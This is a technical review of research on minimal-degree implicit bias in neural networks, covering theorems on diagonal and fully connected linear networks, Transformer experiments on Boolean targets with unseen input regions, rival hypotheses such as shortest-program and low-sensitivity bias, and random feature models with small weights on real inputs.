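Theorem 15 of Abbe and colleagues covers diagonal networks of every depth L ≥ 2. It assumes that all parameters start at independent random values between −α and α, with α below ½. For any tolerance ε > 0, there is a threshold such that if α is also below it, then with probability 1 gradient flow fits the seen domain and leaves a coefficient smaller than ε on the frozen input. The other inputs need random starting values because if an input's two weights start exactly equal, their product can never become negative, so the network cannot learn a negative coefficient.

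The proof follows the two-layer calculation. The unlearned part r shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t), regardless of the chain for xₖ, so r is almost zero after a time of about log(1/ε). If the chain's weights start small enough, their product is still tiny at that point. It stays tiny because r never changes sign, so the offset and the product each keep moving in one direction, and their combined remaining change is only the small r that is left.

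The proof's threshold can be far stricter than necessary. At depth 2, with B = 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the proof requires starting weights below about 1.4×10⁻⁸, but 0.037 is small enough in the exact calculation. The gap is this large because the proof treats the product as growing at its maximum initial rate for the whole period, although growth slows as r shrinks.

Greater depth makes the condition easier to meet. With three weights in the chain, each weight's gradient contains the product of the other two, so small weights slow the chain even more. If all three start at a, each equals a/(1−ab) during training, and its cube is the weight on xₖ. For B = 1, the frozen input ends with 0.0001% of the constant at a = 0.01, 0.14% at a = 0.1 and 38% at a = 0.5. A tolerance of 0.01 now allows starting weights of about 0.18. Abbe and colleagues prove that their threshold also rises with depth.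 In this example, it rises to about 0.04 at depth 3 and 0.13 at depth 4.

Depth has a similar effect in a different problem, where there are too few examples to determine a linear function. Diagonal networks with small starting weights then favour solutions whose coefficients have a small sum of absolute values. In *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, Matt and Stöger (2025) derived upper and lower bounds on how far the learned solution is from the one that minimizes this sum, at a given starting scale. Their experiments suggest that networks of depth 3 or more may generalize better, particularly at starting scales that people use in practice.

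### Why the offset needs fewer factors

Small starting weights slow the growth of every input's coefficient, including those of inputs the network has to use. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the time a coefficient takes to grow as a distance divided by a speed. The distance depends on the starting weights in the chain, and the speed depends on how strongly the input correlates with the remaining error. In a three-layer network, this time is proportional to 1/s when the starting weights have scale s.

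For an ordinary input, no other parameter can remove the error, so the speed stays high until the chain has grown. For a frozen input, the output offset removes the error in a time that hardly depends on s, so the speed falls to almost zero long before the chain could have grown.

The networks that Zhao and colleagues analyse have no separate offset, and adding one as another chain of the same length would not create a preference for degree 0. The offset would learn at the same speed as the frozen input's coefficient, so the starting weights would determine how large each becomes. At depth 2, if both weights for the offset start at a′ and both weights for xₖ start at a, the offset and the coefficient of xₖ keep the ratio a′² to a² throughout training. Making all the starting weights a thousand times smaller does not change this ratio. The preference in Theorem 15 requires both small starting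 weights and an offset that acts directly on the output.

### Fully connected networks

In a fully connected network, each unit in the first hidden layer has an offset and a weight on the frozen input. Both multiply the constant 1, so they receive the same gradient and the difference between them never changes. If all parameters start small and the first-layer offsets contribute almost nothing to the learned constant, the frozen input also contributes almost nothing. Its contribution therefore depends on how training divides the constant between the first-layer offsets and those in later layers.

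In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) independently described the same imbalance. In a two-layer linear network, an output offset changes the output immediately, while small weights in the layer above weaken the effect of a first-layer offset. They also found that linear networks with offsets, and convolutional networks trained on images of handwritten digits, initially give nearly the same answer to every input, close to the average label. The networks learn to distinguish between inputs only later.

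However, learning the constant first is not enough to produce the minimal-degree interpolator. Most of the theory by Rubruck and colleagues concerns linear networks whose only offset is in the first layer, where it acts exactly like an extra input fixed at 1. Such a network still learns the average early, but its training does not favor the offset over a frozen input. With ordinary digit images, convolutional networks learned the average early even without offsets, because the images resemble one another enough to provide a constant signal. The effect disappeared when the researchers placed each digit class in its own region of a larger image.

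Theorem 18 of Abbe and colleagues shows that the output offset wins in two-layer fully connected networks, under two conditions. The target must depend on at least one input besides the frozen one. The starting values must also satisfy

‖w₂‖² > ‖W₁‖² + ‖b₁‖²/γ,

where w₂ holds the output weights, W₁ the first-layer weights on the inputs that vary, and b₁ the first-layer offsets, each measured by its sum of squares. In this formula the weights on the frozen input are already merged into b₁. The merged vector moves at twice the normal speed, so γ = 2. If all the starting values shrink together by a common factor α, the contribution of b₁ to the output tends to zero.

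The proof divides training into three phases. First, the output offset fits the constant while all other parameters stay small. Then W₁ and w₂ grow to fit the remaining coefficients. In the last phase, the error shrinks exponentially, too fast for any parameter to move far.

The middle phase is the difficult one because the frozen input shares w₂ with the other inputs, whereas in a diagonal network it has its own chain. As w₂ grows to fit the other inputs, it also amplifies b₁, which disturbs the constant that the network has already learned and speeds up the learning of b₁. The condition on the starting values limits these effects. Gradient flow preserves the difference between the two sides of the inequality, so w₂ remains the larger, and the coefficients of the other inputs learn at a guaranteed minimum speed.

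Common starting weights do not satisfy the condition. By default, the software library PyTorch draws each weight uniformly between ±1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. With m hidden units, the expected sum of squares is then about m/3 for W₁ and 1/3 for w₂, so the inequality fails by a factor of roughly m. Abbe and colleagues need the condition only for the middle phase of their proof, and nothing in the mechanism suggests that the effect disappears without it.

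The theorem also applies only in the limit. Its bound on b₁ shrinks like 1/√(log log(1/α₁)), where α₁ bounds the size of the parameters at the end of the first phase. Even for α₁ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, this expression is about 0.43. Experiments are needed to determine how much leakage to expect at realistic scales.

### The conjecture for deeper networks

Conjecture 17 extends the claim to fully connected linear networks of any depth L ≥ 2 and drops the condition on the starting values. As the starting scale tends to zero, the first-layer offsets and their contribution to the output should vanish, while the weights in every layer stay bounded. The first phase of the two-layer proof carries over because, at the start, the gradient of the output offset has a fixed size and all other gradients shrink with the starting scale. The last phase also applies to deeper networks that reach its starting point. Abbe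 and colleagues expected the middle phase to need several separate steps.

No one appears to have published a proof or a counterexample since 2024. Work on related problems gives an idea of the difficulty. Networks with small starting weights often learn in stages, staying near one point where the gradient almost vanishes before moving to the next. *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025) reports that this pattern had been rigorously proved only for diagonal linear networks and, under assumptions about the data, for two-layer networks. It analyses a wider class of networks, but only up to the first such point after they leave the origin. Zhao and colleagues extended the full staged description to deep diagonal networks with generic starting directions, but the inputs in those networks still do not share weights.

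The experiments support the conjecture. In 2022, Abbe and colleagues trained linear networks with hidden layers of 256 units on the target 1 + 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4x₃ − … − 11x₁₀ + 12x₁₁, freezing one input at a time. With x₁₁ frozen, an equal split of the constant would give a GOTU error of (1−12)² = 121, and the minimal-degree interpolator gives 4×12² = 576. With PyTorch's default starting range, the errors were closer to the minimal-degree values, and further from the equal-split ones, in deeper networks. Reducing the starting range in a three-layer network had the same effect. For a layer with 256 inputs, they tried ranges from ±1/16 down to about one millionth.

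In the later test, Abbe and colleagues trained a four-layer network on all 8,192 settings of 13 inputs, with none frozen, and measured how much each layer's offsets contributed to the learned constant. As the starting scale decreased, the output offset came to account for the whole constant, and the contributions of the other three layers went to zero.

Depth may also help for a simpler reason that the conjecture leaves out. A network with L layers has L sets of offsets that can supply the constant, so the first layer's share of the constant could fall as L grows, even if the starting weights do not shrink. The 2022 depth experiment kept the default starting range and does not separate this effect from the slower learning of long chains of layers.

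## Transformers and multilayer networks on two-valued inputs

No theorem on minimal-degree bias covers networks with nonlinear activations whose layers are all trained, which includes nearly every network in practical use. The evidence for the bias in these networks comes from experiments, most of them by Abbe and colleagues. The bias weakened or disappeared in some set-ups, and these exceptions help compare minimal degree with other proposals about what Transformers tend to learn.

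### Three targets on 15 bits

There are 32,768 possible 15-bit patterns, few enough to list. Abbe and colleagues trained each network with squared loss on every pattern in the seen domain until the loss fell below 0.01. To find out which interpolator the network had learned, they ran it on all 32,768 patterns and computed the Fourier–Walsh coefficients of the learned function. They averaged the results over 10 runs.

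| Target | Missing from training | Minimal-degree interpolator | Its GOTU error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ = x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₁x₃ | all inputs with x₁x₂x₃ = −1 | x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂ | 19.25 |
| f₂ = x₁x₂ | x₁ = x₂ = −1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 16 |
| f₃ = x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄ + … + x₁₅x₁x₂ | x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = −1 | f₃ with x₁x₂x₃ replaced by x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + 1 | 64 |

The target f₃ is the sum of all 15 products of three neighbouring bits, with the bits arranged in a circle, so moving every bit one place around the circle leaves f₃ unchanged. Its minimal-degree interpolator lacks this symmetry because it treats the first three bits differently. A network biased towards symmetric functions would therefore keep the term x₁x₂x₃. The target also depends on all 15 bits, which puts it outside the sparse regime of the random-feature theorem.

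A Transformer processes its input as a sequence of positions. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions. These experiments used an encoder-only Transformer, in which every position can attend to every other. The model turned each bit into a vector of 256 numbers, combined it with a learned vector that marks the position (a position embedding), passed the results through 12 layers, and output a single number.

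On all three targets, the coefficients of the replaceable higher-degree terms ended close to zero. For f₃, the exact minimal-degree interpolator has a squared error of 64 on one eighth of the inputs and none elsewhere, which averages to 8 over the whole domain. The trained Transformers' squared error averaged 8.14, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The cyclic symmetry of f₃ evidently had little influence.

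With 40 input bits, the Transformer also came close to the minimal-degree interpolator, both on x₁x₂ and on three-bit majority when voters 1 and 2 were never both −1 in training. The function it learned for majority lacked nearly all of the cubic term and no longer treated the three voters symmetrically.

### Leakage in other networks

Two other architectures gave less clear results on the same targets. Both put most of the weight on the lower-degree replacement, but a visible share of the original higher-degree term remained. One was a multilayer perceptron, in which each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, with four hidden layers of 512, 1,024, 512 and 64 units. The other was a mean-field network, which has one wide hidden layer (65,536 units here) and outputs the average of the units' contributions.

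When irrelevant inputs were added to x₁x₂, raising the total from 15 to 40, the random feature model leaked less, but the perceptron and the mean-field network leaked about as much as before. Abbe and colleagues had expected this difference, because a network that trains its first layer can learn which inputs matter. The Transformer's leakage did not change either, but it was already small.

In a perceptron trained on x₁x₂, leakage did increase with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. It stayed below one half at every rate that worked, and training failed above a rate of 0.2. The main experiments mostly used rates between 0.0001 and 0.001 for networks other than the Transformer. Abbe and colleagues report the effect without explaining it, but it means that a perceptron's leakage depends partly on the training settings.

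### Retrained Transformers in 2026

Ma and colleagues trained standard Transformers on the same four tasks, with five runs each, as a baseline for their work on attention masks. All five runs on x₁x₂ got the unseen inputs wrong, which seems to repeat the earlier results. But accuracy is a coarse measure here, because the output on the missing pattern is 4α−3, which is negative, and therefore wrong, whenever the leakage α is below 0.75.

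If the test inputs cover all patterns equally, the exact minimal-degree interpolator of x₁x₂ has an average squared error of 4, and a leakage of α reduces it to 4(1−α)². The five runs averaged 1.41, which corresponds to a leakage of about 41%. Two variants with extra trainable attention parameters that carried no information about the task gave nearly the same errors, 1.42 and 1.39.

The same calculation gives a leakage of about 12% for f₁, where the unseen error was 14.98 instead of 19.25, and about 41% for three-bit majority. It gives roughly 29% for f₃, but this figure is imprecise because the runs varied widely and did not interpolate the seen inputs, classifying only 94% of them correctly.

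The accuracy on majority fits this picture. When voters 1 and 2 both vote −1 and voter 3 votes +1, a function with leakage α outputs 1−2α, which has the wrong sign if α is below one half and the right sign if it is above. When voter 3 also votes −1, the sign is right regardless of α. Each run should therefore score either 50% or 100% on the unseen inputs. Ma and colleagues report an average of 60.1% with a standard deviation of 22.3, almost exactly what four runs at 50% and one at 100% would give.

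On every task, the average run is nearer to the minimal-degree interpolator than to the target, so the direction of the effect has held up, but the near-zero leakage has not. Differences in model size or training settings may explain this, as they can in perceptrons. An encoder-only Transformer does not guarantee an almost exact minimal-degree solution.

### Few irrelevant inputs

Abbe and colleagues also reduced the ambient dimension until it matched the number of bits in the target. For x₁x₂ with (−1,−1) missing, the random feature model's bias weakened in lower dimensions, as its theory suggests. The simplified penalties from the random-feature calculation give a leakage of 56% when x₁ and x₂ are the only inputs. The Transformer, however, kept a strong bias even in low dimensions.

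The Transformer behaved differently when the target was the product x₁x₂x₃x₄ with x₁ frozen at 1, for which the minimal-degree interpolator is x₂x₃x₄. It almost recovered the true four-bit product when there were no other inputs, but when a few irrelevant bits were added, the coefficient of that product fell rapidly and the Transformer learned x₂x₃x₄ instead.

Abbe and colleagues conclude that the bias can be weak when the ambient dimension is small compared with the degree of the target and the number of bits in the missing pattern. The bias can appear even without irrelevant inputs. The target f₃ uses all 15 of its bits, and the Transformer still replaced x₁x₂x₃. However, f₃ has degree 3 and its missing pattern involves only three of the 15 bits, whereas the four-bit product has a degree equal to its number of inputs.

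### Causal attention

The Transformers behind most language models use causal attention, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. This gives the model some information about order even without position embeddings. Abbe and colleagues tested causal attention on products of two of 16 bits, with one of the two frozen at 1. The learned function has the form (1−α)xⱼ + αxᵢxⱼ, where xᵢ is the frozen bit and α is the leakage.

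| Positions multiplied | Frozen position | Leakage without position embeddings | Leakage with position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 15 and 16 | 15 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 15 and 16 | 16 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3 and 9 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 3 and 9 | 9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 and 14 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 and 14 | 14 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Without position embeddings, the bias disappears in two of the eight placements, both of which have the frozen bit at one end of the sequence, next to its partner. The standard deviation over 10 runs was 0.04 in each case, so chance variation between runs does not explain these results. Restoring the position embeddings removes the leakage at the end of the sequence and reduces it to 0.17 at the start. With attention in both directions, leakage was negligible wherever the bits were.

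Since the GOTU error for a frozen bit in this product is 4(1−α)², a leakage of 0.55 lowers it from 4 to about 0.8. The error falls because the network learns a mixture of the two candidate functions, but it still has not found the product. Abbe and colleagues do not settle why the result depends on position. They regard causal attention as an unnatural choice for inputs with no inherent order, but their results show that which interpolator a Transformer learns can depend on where the relevant bits are.

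### The shortest program

A rival proposal is that Transformers learn the shortest program that fits the data, in a programming language suited to their architecture. One such language, RASP, has no loops, and its operations imitate the layers of a Transformer. One applies a function separately at every position, and another selects and combines values from different positions, as attention does. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, by Hattie Zhou and colleagues, introduced RASP-L, a version that keeps the operations they considered learnable. For example, a RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it cannot do general arithmetic on positions.

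Their counterexample to minimal-degree bias uses 20 bits with values 0 and 1. The target is the logical AND, which equals 1 only if every bit is 1. Half of the training examples are all ones, and the others contain a single 0 at a random position in the first 15 bits. The test inputs are the same except that any 0 is among the last five bits, which were always 1 in training. The minimal-degree interpolator ignores those five bits and outputs 1 on every test input, so it is right half the time, while the trained Transformer was right every time.

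Zhou and colleagues explain this with a one-line RASP-L program that searches for a 0 anywhere in the input. Restricting the search to the first 15 positions would take extra work and would not improve the fit. They add that the explanation applies only to Transformers and that the result does not hold for multilayer perceptrons.

The experiment shows that the Transformer used bits that never varied in training. This contradicts the minimal-degree prediction, but it does not show that the Transformer chose a function of high degree. Training contains only 16 distinct inputs out of about a million, and none has more than one 0. On those inputs the AND function equals x₁+…+x₁₅−14, which has degree 1 and is the minimal-degree interpolator. But x₁+…+x₂₀−19 also has degree 1, fits the same data, and is right on every test input. Only the degree profile makes the first function minimal, since in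 ±1 notation its squared linear coefficients add up to 3.75 and the second's add up to 5.

Abbe and colleagues replied that this is a boundary case because all 20 inputs are relevant. They pointed to the four-bit product, where the bias returned after they added a few inputs. Their reply is plausible, but the four-bit experiment is indirect evidence about AND. A direct test would add irrelevant, varying bits to the AND task.

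Program length also doesn't easily explain the result of the simplest main test. Once a RASP-L program has picked out x₁ and x₂, it can compute either x₁x₂ or x₁+x₂−1 in a single step, because the language allows any function of two values at each position. The two programs are equally long, yet the Transformers moved strongly toward the sum. Program length and minimal degree do agree when the target is a product of two bits, one of them frozen, and the input contains many irrelevant bits, since copying one bit is simpler than finding and multiplying two.

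A short RASP program also may not guarantee easy learning. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues in an appendix that a small Transformer might find a short program by chance, but that a large, randomly initialized one would probably mix many computations chaotically. Zhou and colleagues present their conjecture as a way to predict behaviour and do not claim that trained weights resemble a compiled program. They also note that finding the shortest program for a given training set is probably intractable, which limits how often anyone can apply the rule in advance.

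### Treating all positions alike

The two exceptions with few irrelevant inputs, the AND of all 20 bits and the product of all four bits, do not depend on the order of the bits, a property that neither degree nor program length measures. Their minimal-degree alternatives depend on the order because they leave out particular positions. Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel (2024) argue in *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers* that infinitely wide Transformers favour functions that stay the same when the positions in the sequence are rearranged.

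The same appendix to *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* describes one way this could happen. If a Transformer makes little use of its position embeddings, its first layer roughly averages all the inputs. That average determines the number of −1s, and so the product of all the bits. To compute x₂x₃x₄ instead, the network has to distinguish x₁ from the other bits.

This would also explain why the two-bit product behaved differently in low dimensions. With only two inputs, x₁x₂ and x₁+x₂−1 both ignore order, so a preference for order-independent functions cannot favour the true product. With irrelevant bits, the network has to distinguish positions to fit the seen domain, and the order-independent function loses most of its advantage. The explanation fits these cases but remains a conjecture, and it does not account for the strong preference for x₁+x₂−1.

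### Sensitivity to single bits

Several researchers have proposed that Transformers favour functions whose output rarely changes when one input bit flips. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) define the sensitivity of a function f at an input x as the squared change in f when one bit flips, summed over all bits. The average sensitivity is the mean of this sum over all inputs.

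For ±1 inputs, this is closely related to degree. The average squared change from flipping one bit is four times that bit's Boolean influence. Adding over all bits counts each product once for every bit in it, which gives

average sensitivity = 4 Σ_T |T| f̂(T)²,

where |T| is the number of bits in the product. A high-degree term therefore costs more than a low-degree term with the same coefficient, but only in proportion to its degree. The degree profile gives the highest degree absolute priority. A rule that minimized average sensitivity would accept a small cubic term in order to avoid several lower-degree ones.

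The two rules therefore disagree on the main test cases. For f₁, choosing the minimal-degree interpolator reduces the sensitivity from 38.5 to 19.25. For x₁x₂, the target and the minimal-degree interpolator both have sensitivity 8, while an even mixture of them has sensitivity 4. For f₃, the minimal-degree interpolator has sensitivity 204, compared with 180 for the target, because seven lower-degree terms replace a single cubic term.

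The next table shows the leakage that minimizes average sensitivity along the line between the minimal-degree interpolator and the target. It also shows the leakage calculated above from the retrained Transformers' errors.

| Target | Leakage with the lowest sensitivity | Leakage from the errors in Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.33 | about 0.12 |
| f₂ | 0.50 | about 0.41 |
| f₃ | 0.75 | roughly 0.29 |
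| Three-bit majority | 0.75 | about 0.41 |

In the experiments by Abbe and colleagues, the Transformer's leakage was small on all four targets, which favours minimal degree over minimal sensitivity. The 2026 values lie between the two predictions, and the estimate for x₁x₂ is closer to the minimal-sensitivity prediction.

Low sensitivity gives the better prediction on the AND task. Among non-constant functions that output only 0 or 1, the AND of all 20 bits has the lowest possible average sensitivity, because it equals 1 on only one input. The AND of the first 15 bits is 24 times as sensitive. The type of output may also matter, since Zhou and colleagues trained their network to predict a label, whereas the networks of Abbe and colleagues had to output an exact number, which makes a function such as x₁+x₂−1 a natural candidate.

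Kövér and colleagues also prove a form of low-sensitivity bias for Transformers with random weights. Let N be the number of input bits, D the size of the vectors inside the model and L the number of layers. With probability 1, once N is large enough, at least N^((D−1)/(2L)−5) inputs keep the same classification when any single bit is flipped. A randomly chosen function of many bits has even one such input only about 63% of the time, so the result reflects the architecture and not just how common insensitive functions are. The proof assumes a version of layer normalization, a rescaling step, without the small constant that usually prevents division by zero. With that constant, the model is even more limited, and for long enough inputs it can represent only constant functions at a fixed margin of confidence.

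Sensitivity in this sense ranks functions very differently from degree. The function that returns the first bit has degree 1, but flipping that bit always changes the output, so the theorem rules it out for long inputs. The majority of an odd number N of bits has degree N, but for most inputs no single flip changes the output, so the theorem allows it. In the experiments by Kövér and colleagues, Transformers learned both functions at moderate lengths but failed on the parity of all bits.

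The theorem does not imply which interpolator a transformer will learn in the 15-bit experiments, because both x₁x₂ and x₁+x₂−1 change at every input when x₁ flips. The result is also asymptotic. For a model with 12 layers and vectors of size 256, the lower bound at N = 15 would be about four million inputs, more than a hundred times the number of possible inputs.

### Low frequencies

Neural networks that learn functions of continuous inputs usually fit slowly varying components before rapidly varying ones, a tendency known as spectral bias. Abbe and colleagues note that for functions of bits, degree plays a role similar to frequency. A product of bits changes sign whenever one of its bits flips, so a product of more bits changes sign more often across the domain.

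Spectral bias describes the order in which a network learns functions, while minimal-degree bias describes the function it ends up with. The two could be connected if terms compete to fit the data first, as the output offset and the frozen input do in a linear network. If x₁+x₂−1 fits the seen data before the coefficient of x₁x₂ has grown much, little of the product remains in the learned function as leakage.

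On two-valued inputs, biases toward low frequency and low degree favour the same functions, so the experiments above cannot distinguish between them. Neither bias predicts the use of the frozen bits in the AND task or the leakage under causal attention. Inputs with three or more values make the two biases easier to distinguish, because a function can then vary quickly along a single coordinate. On such inputs, Transformers do not always learn a minimal-degree interpolator.

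### Theory for idealized Transformers

Two theoretical results from 2026 address the question but don't settle it. Lintilhac shows that Transformers can represent functions with few, mostly low-degree terms at flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes barely affect the loss. A learner that always found the flattest solution would therefore have a guarantee on its test error. That learner is an idealization, and the guarantee covers only new samples from the training distribution, not a region that training omits entirely.

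In *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, Davidovich and Ringel (2026) study which tasks a Transformer can extend to larger problems in the limit where it is infinitely wide and can represent any function. They say that a Transformer captures a task if, after training on instances up to some fixed size T₀, it needs only about log(T/T₀) further examples to handle instances of size T.

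The main bound comes from how much computation it takes to produce the network's answer. In one version of the limit, the trained network is a kernel method, and random sampling can estimate the similarities it relies on in about T³ steps for inputs of length T. If the Transformer captured a task, this calculation would solve most instances of the task in roughly T³ steps, so the Transformer cannot capture tasks that need substantially more computation. If finite networks approach the limit quickly enough, the bound improves to about T² and also covers networks whose internal features change during training.

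In Davidovich and Ringel's experiments, Transformers captured sorting and a simple pattern-copying task. They failed to parse a context-free grammar, as the bound predicts, but they also failed to find shortest paths and minimum cuts in graphs, which the bound allows. Low computational complexity is thus necessary in this theory, but not sufficient, for Transformers to capture a task.

The amount of computation a function needs also differs from its degree. Multiplying k bits takes about k steps, however high the degree, and Davidovich and Ringel use such products as an example of functions that can require many samples yet be easy to compute. Both x₁x₂ and x₁+x₂−1 are far below their limit, so we can't tell from the theory which one an infinitely wide Transformer would learn.

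A proof might start from the kernel version of the limit, by calculating the eigenvalues of the Transformer kernel and checking whether they fall steeply with degree, as they do in random feature models. Davidovich and Ringel conjecture that most of the kernel's weight lies on simple functions of few inputs, but they do not derive how that weight depends on degree.

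## Real-valued inputs and very small random weights

A random feature model can keep its preference for low degree on any real inputs if its random first-layer weights are small enough. When the inputs were bits, the weights shrank as the number of inputs grew. Pushkin and colleagues instead fix the number of inputs and shrink the weights directly, and they no longer require the target to be sparse. In what they call the small features regime, every first-layer weight and offset has mean 0 and variance ε, and ε tends to zero.

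### What Theorem 4.2 guarantees

The theorem allows any seen domain, such as a few points, a grid or a whole plane. Its main condition concerns the activation, which must be a polynomial

σ(z) = β₀ + β₁z + … + β_p z^p

with no zero coefficients. For example, (1+z)² qualifies and z² does not. The target is a polynomial of degree at most p.

Let p* be the lowest degree of any polynomial that fits the seen domain. With enough random features, the model can fit the seen domain exactly. Its minimum-norm solution comes arbitrarily close to the set of polynomials of degree p* or less as the number of features N goes to infinity and then ε goes to zero.

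Pushkin and colleagues allow the weights to follow any distribution with finite moments, not only a normal one. Their proof also requires the distribution to be varied enough for the model to express every polynomial up to degree p. If the target is not a polynomial, training proceeds as if the target were its best polynomial approximation of degree p on the seen domain.

The smallest case has one input x, which is always 1 in training, and the target value 1. As N goes to infinity, the minimum-norm solution becomes K(x,1)/K(1,1), where K(x,y) is the average of σ(wx+b)σ(wy+b) over the random weight w and offset b. For σ(z) = (1+z)² this gives

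1 + ε(x² + 4x − 5),

up to terms of order ε². The output at the unseen input x = −1 is about 1−8ε, so it approaches the constant as the weights shrink. Pushkin and colleagues ran the same task with two inputs and ε = 0.0025, and the model converged to the constant.

### Correlated coefficients

The proof starts by expanding the activation around zero. A term of degree k first appears in the k-th power of w·x+b, provided β_k is not zero. The term's mean squared coefficient is of order ε^k, compared with (1/d)^k on bits, so expressing it requires output weights with a squared norm of about 1/ε^k.

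On bits, a similar price list was almost the whole proof, because the coefficients of different products were uncorrelated. On real inputs they are not. With two inputs and the activation (1+z)², a feature expands to

(1+b)² + 2(1+b)w₁x₁ + 2(1+b)w₂x₂ + w₁²x₁² + 2w₁w₂x₁x₂ + w₂²x₂².

If x₁ is ±1, then x₁² equals 1 and its term merges with the constant, but if x₁ is real-valued, x₁² is a separate function. Its coefficient w₁² and the constant (1+b)² are never negative, so the average of their product is positive. Changing the sign of w₁ affects neither coefficient, so the earlier symmetry argument fails.

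The penalty on a function g is now the quadratic form ĝᵀΦ⁻¹ĝ, where ĝ lists the coefficients of g and each entry of the matrix Φ is the average product of two feature coefficients. Because Φ is no longer diagonal, Pushkin and colleagues have to control its off-diagonal entries as well.

They factor out the powers of ε. The entry for two terms of degrees j and k is ε^((j+k)/2) times an entry of another matrix, A, which approaches a fixed matrix as ε tends to zero. In that limit each feature coefficient is a nonzero constant times a different product of powers of the rescaled weights, such as w₁² or w₁w₂. These products are linearly independent, so the limiting matrix is invertible. Correlations can then change the cost by constant factors, but they cannot change its order in ε. For small ε,

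cost(g) ≥ C₁ × (sum over all terms of squared coefficient / ε^degree),

where C₁ is a positive constant.

Some interpolator has degree p*, and its squared norm is at most C₂/ε^(p*). The minimum-norm solution has a squared norm no larger than this, so its squared coefficients at degree k sum to at most (C₂/C₁)·ε^(k−p*), which tends to zero as ε → 0 for every k > p*.

### Which lowest-degree function?

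On real inputs the model reaches the lowest degree but, unlike on bits, it may settle on an unnecessarily complicated function of that degree.

Pushkin and colleagues show this with the target x₂²+x₂+1 and x₁ frozen at 1. No interpolator has a degree below 2. The target has degree 2, and so does any function made by adding (x₁−1) times a linear function to it. They trained a model with 16,384 features, the activation (1+z)² and ε = 0.0025. It learned a quadratic function, as the theorem predicts, but one that depended on x₁.

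The cost formula gives the exact limit. Consider the interpolators x₂²+x₂+1+θ(x₁−1). To leading order, the part of the cost that depends on θ is

(θ²/4 + θ)/ε.

The first term is the price of x₁. The second arises from the correlation between the constant and x₂². Output weights with a positive average produce a positive constant, and they also supply some of the required x₂², because w₂² is never negative. A larger constant therefore makes x₂² cheaper, and a multiple of x₁ can cancel the extra constant wherever x₁ = 1. The minimum is at θ = −2, so the model approaches

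x₂² + x₂ + 3 − 2x₁.

At x₁ = −1 this exceeds the target by 4. This trade-off cannot occur on bits because the square of an input is always 1.

The result also depends on the activation. For the activation β₀+β₁z+β₂z², the same calculation gives θ = −β₁²/(2β₀β₂). The activation 1+z+z² also satisfies the theorem's conditions, but it leads to x₂²+x₂+1.5−0.5x₁.

With targets of higher degree, the learned function may not settle at all. The proof's bound shrinks the terms above degree p*, but below p* it allows coefficients to grow as ε shrinks. Take the target x₂⁴ with x₁ frozen at 1 and the activation 1+z+z²+z³+z⁴. Adding θ(x₁−1) now changes the cost by a multiple of θ²/ε plus a multiple of θ/ε², so the best θ is of order 1/ε. Working out the constants gives a learned function of

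x₂⁴ + 5(1−x₁)/(8ε),

plus terms that stay bounded. It fits the seen domain perfectly and never exceeds degree 4, yet its error at x₁ = −1 grows without limit as the weights shrink. With the activation (1+z)⁴, the contributions to the θ/ε² term cancel and the function stays bounded. Pushkin and colleagues summarise their theorem as convergence to some interpolator of minimum degree. That describes their experiments, but it does not hold for every activation the theorem allows.

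### ReLU and other common activations

Most activations used in practice are not polynomials, so the theorem does not cover them. Pushkin and colleagues tested several of them on the target 1, with x₁ frozen at 1 and the other inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. The minimal-degree interpolator is the constant 1. The models had 15 inputs, 1,024 features and ε = 0.0009.

| Activation | Its value at 0 | Learned constant | Learned coefficient of x₁ |
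|---|---|---|---|
| (1+z)² | 1 | 0.997 | 0.001 |
| ReLU | 0 | 0.564 | 0.430 |
| Shifted ReLU (ReLU minus 1) | −1 | 1.000 | −0.001 |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1+e^(−z)) | 0.5 | 1.000 | −0.001 |
| Softplus, log(1+e^z) | 0.69 | 1.000 | −0.001 |

Every activation except ReLU gave the constant. Pushkin and colleagues suspect that ReLU fails because its value at zero is zero, which for a polynomial would mean β₀ = 0. Subtracting 1 from ReLU restored the constant, which supports this explanation. The smooth function tanh supports it too. Because tanh(z) is zero at zero and almost equal to z for small z, a tanh model with tiny weights is nearly linear. It would split the constant equally between the offset and the weight on x₁, and so learn ½+½x₁.

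Shrinking the first-layer weights and offsets of a ReLU model together cannot change which function it learns, because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If the weights and offsets all shrink by a factor of 10, every feature also shrinks by a factor of 10, and output weights 10 times as large give the same function. The norms of all interpolators therefore grow by a factor of 10, and their ranking by norm does not change.

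The measurements agree. With weights of the ordinary variance 1/d, the ReLU model learned a constant of 0.564 and a coefficient of 0.431, matching the table within measurement error. In the one-input example, an infinitely wide ReLU model outputs exactly 1/π, about 0.32, at x = −1 for every value of ε.

The shift helps less than one might conclude from the table, because it adds a constant part that does not shrink with the weights, while the rest of each feature still shrinks by a factor of √ε whatever its degree. Constants can then be fitted with a relatively small norm, but a linear function's advantage over a more complicated one still does not grow as the weights shrink. For example, if a shifted-ReLU model with one input is trained only at x = 1 and x = 2 with target x, the lowest-degree interpolator is the straight line, which gives −1 at x = −1, but the minimum-norm solution approaches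 about −0.43 there as the weights shrink.

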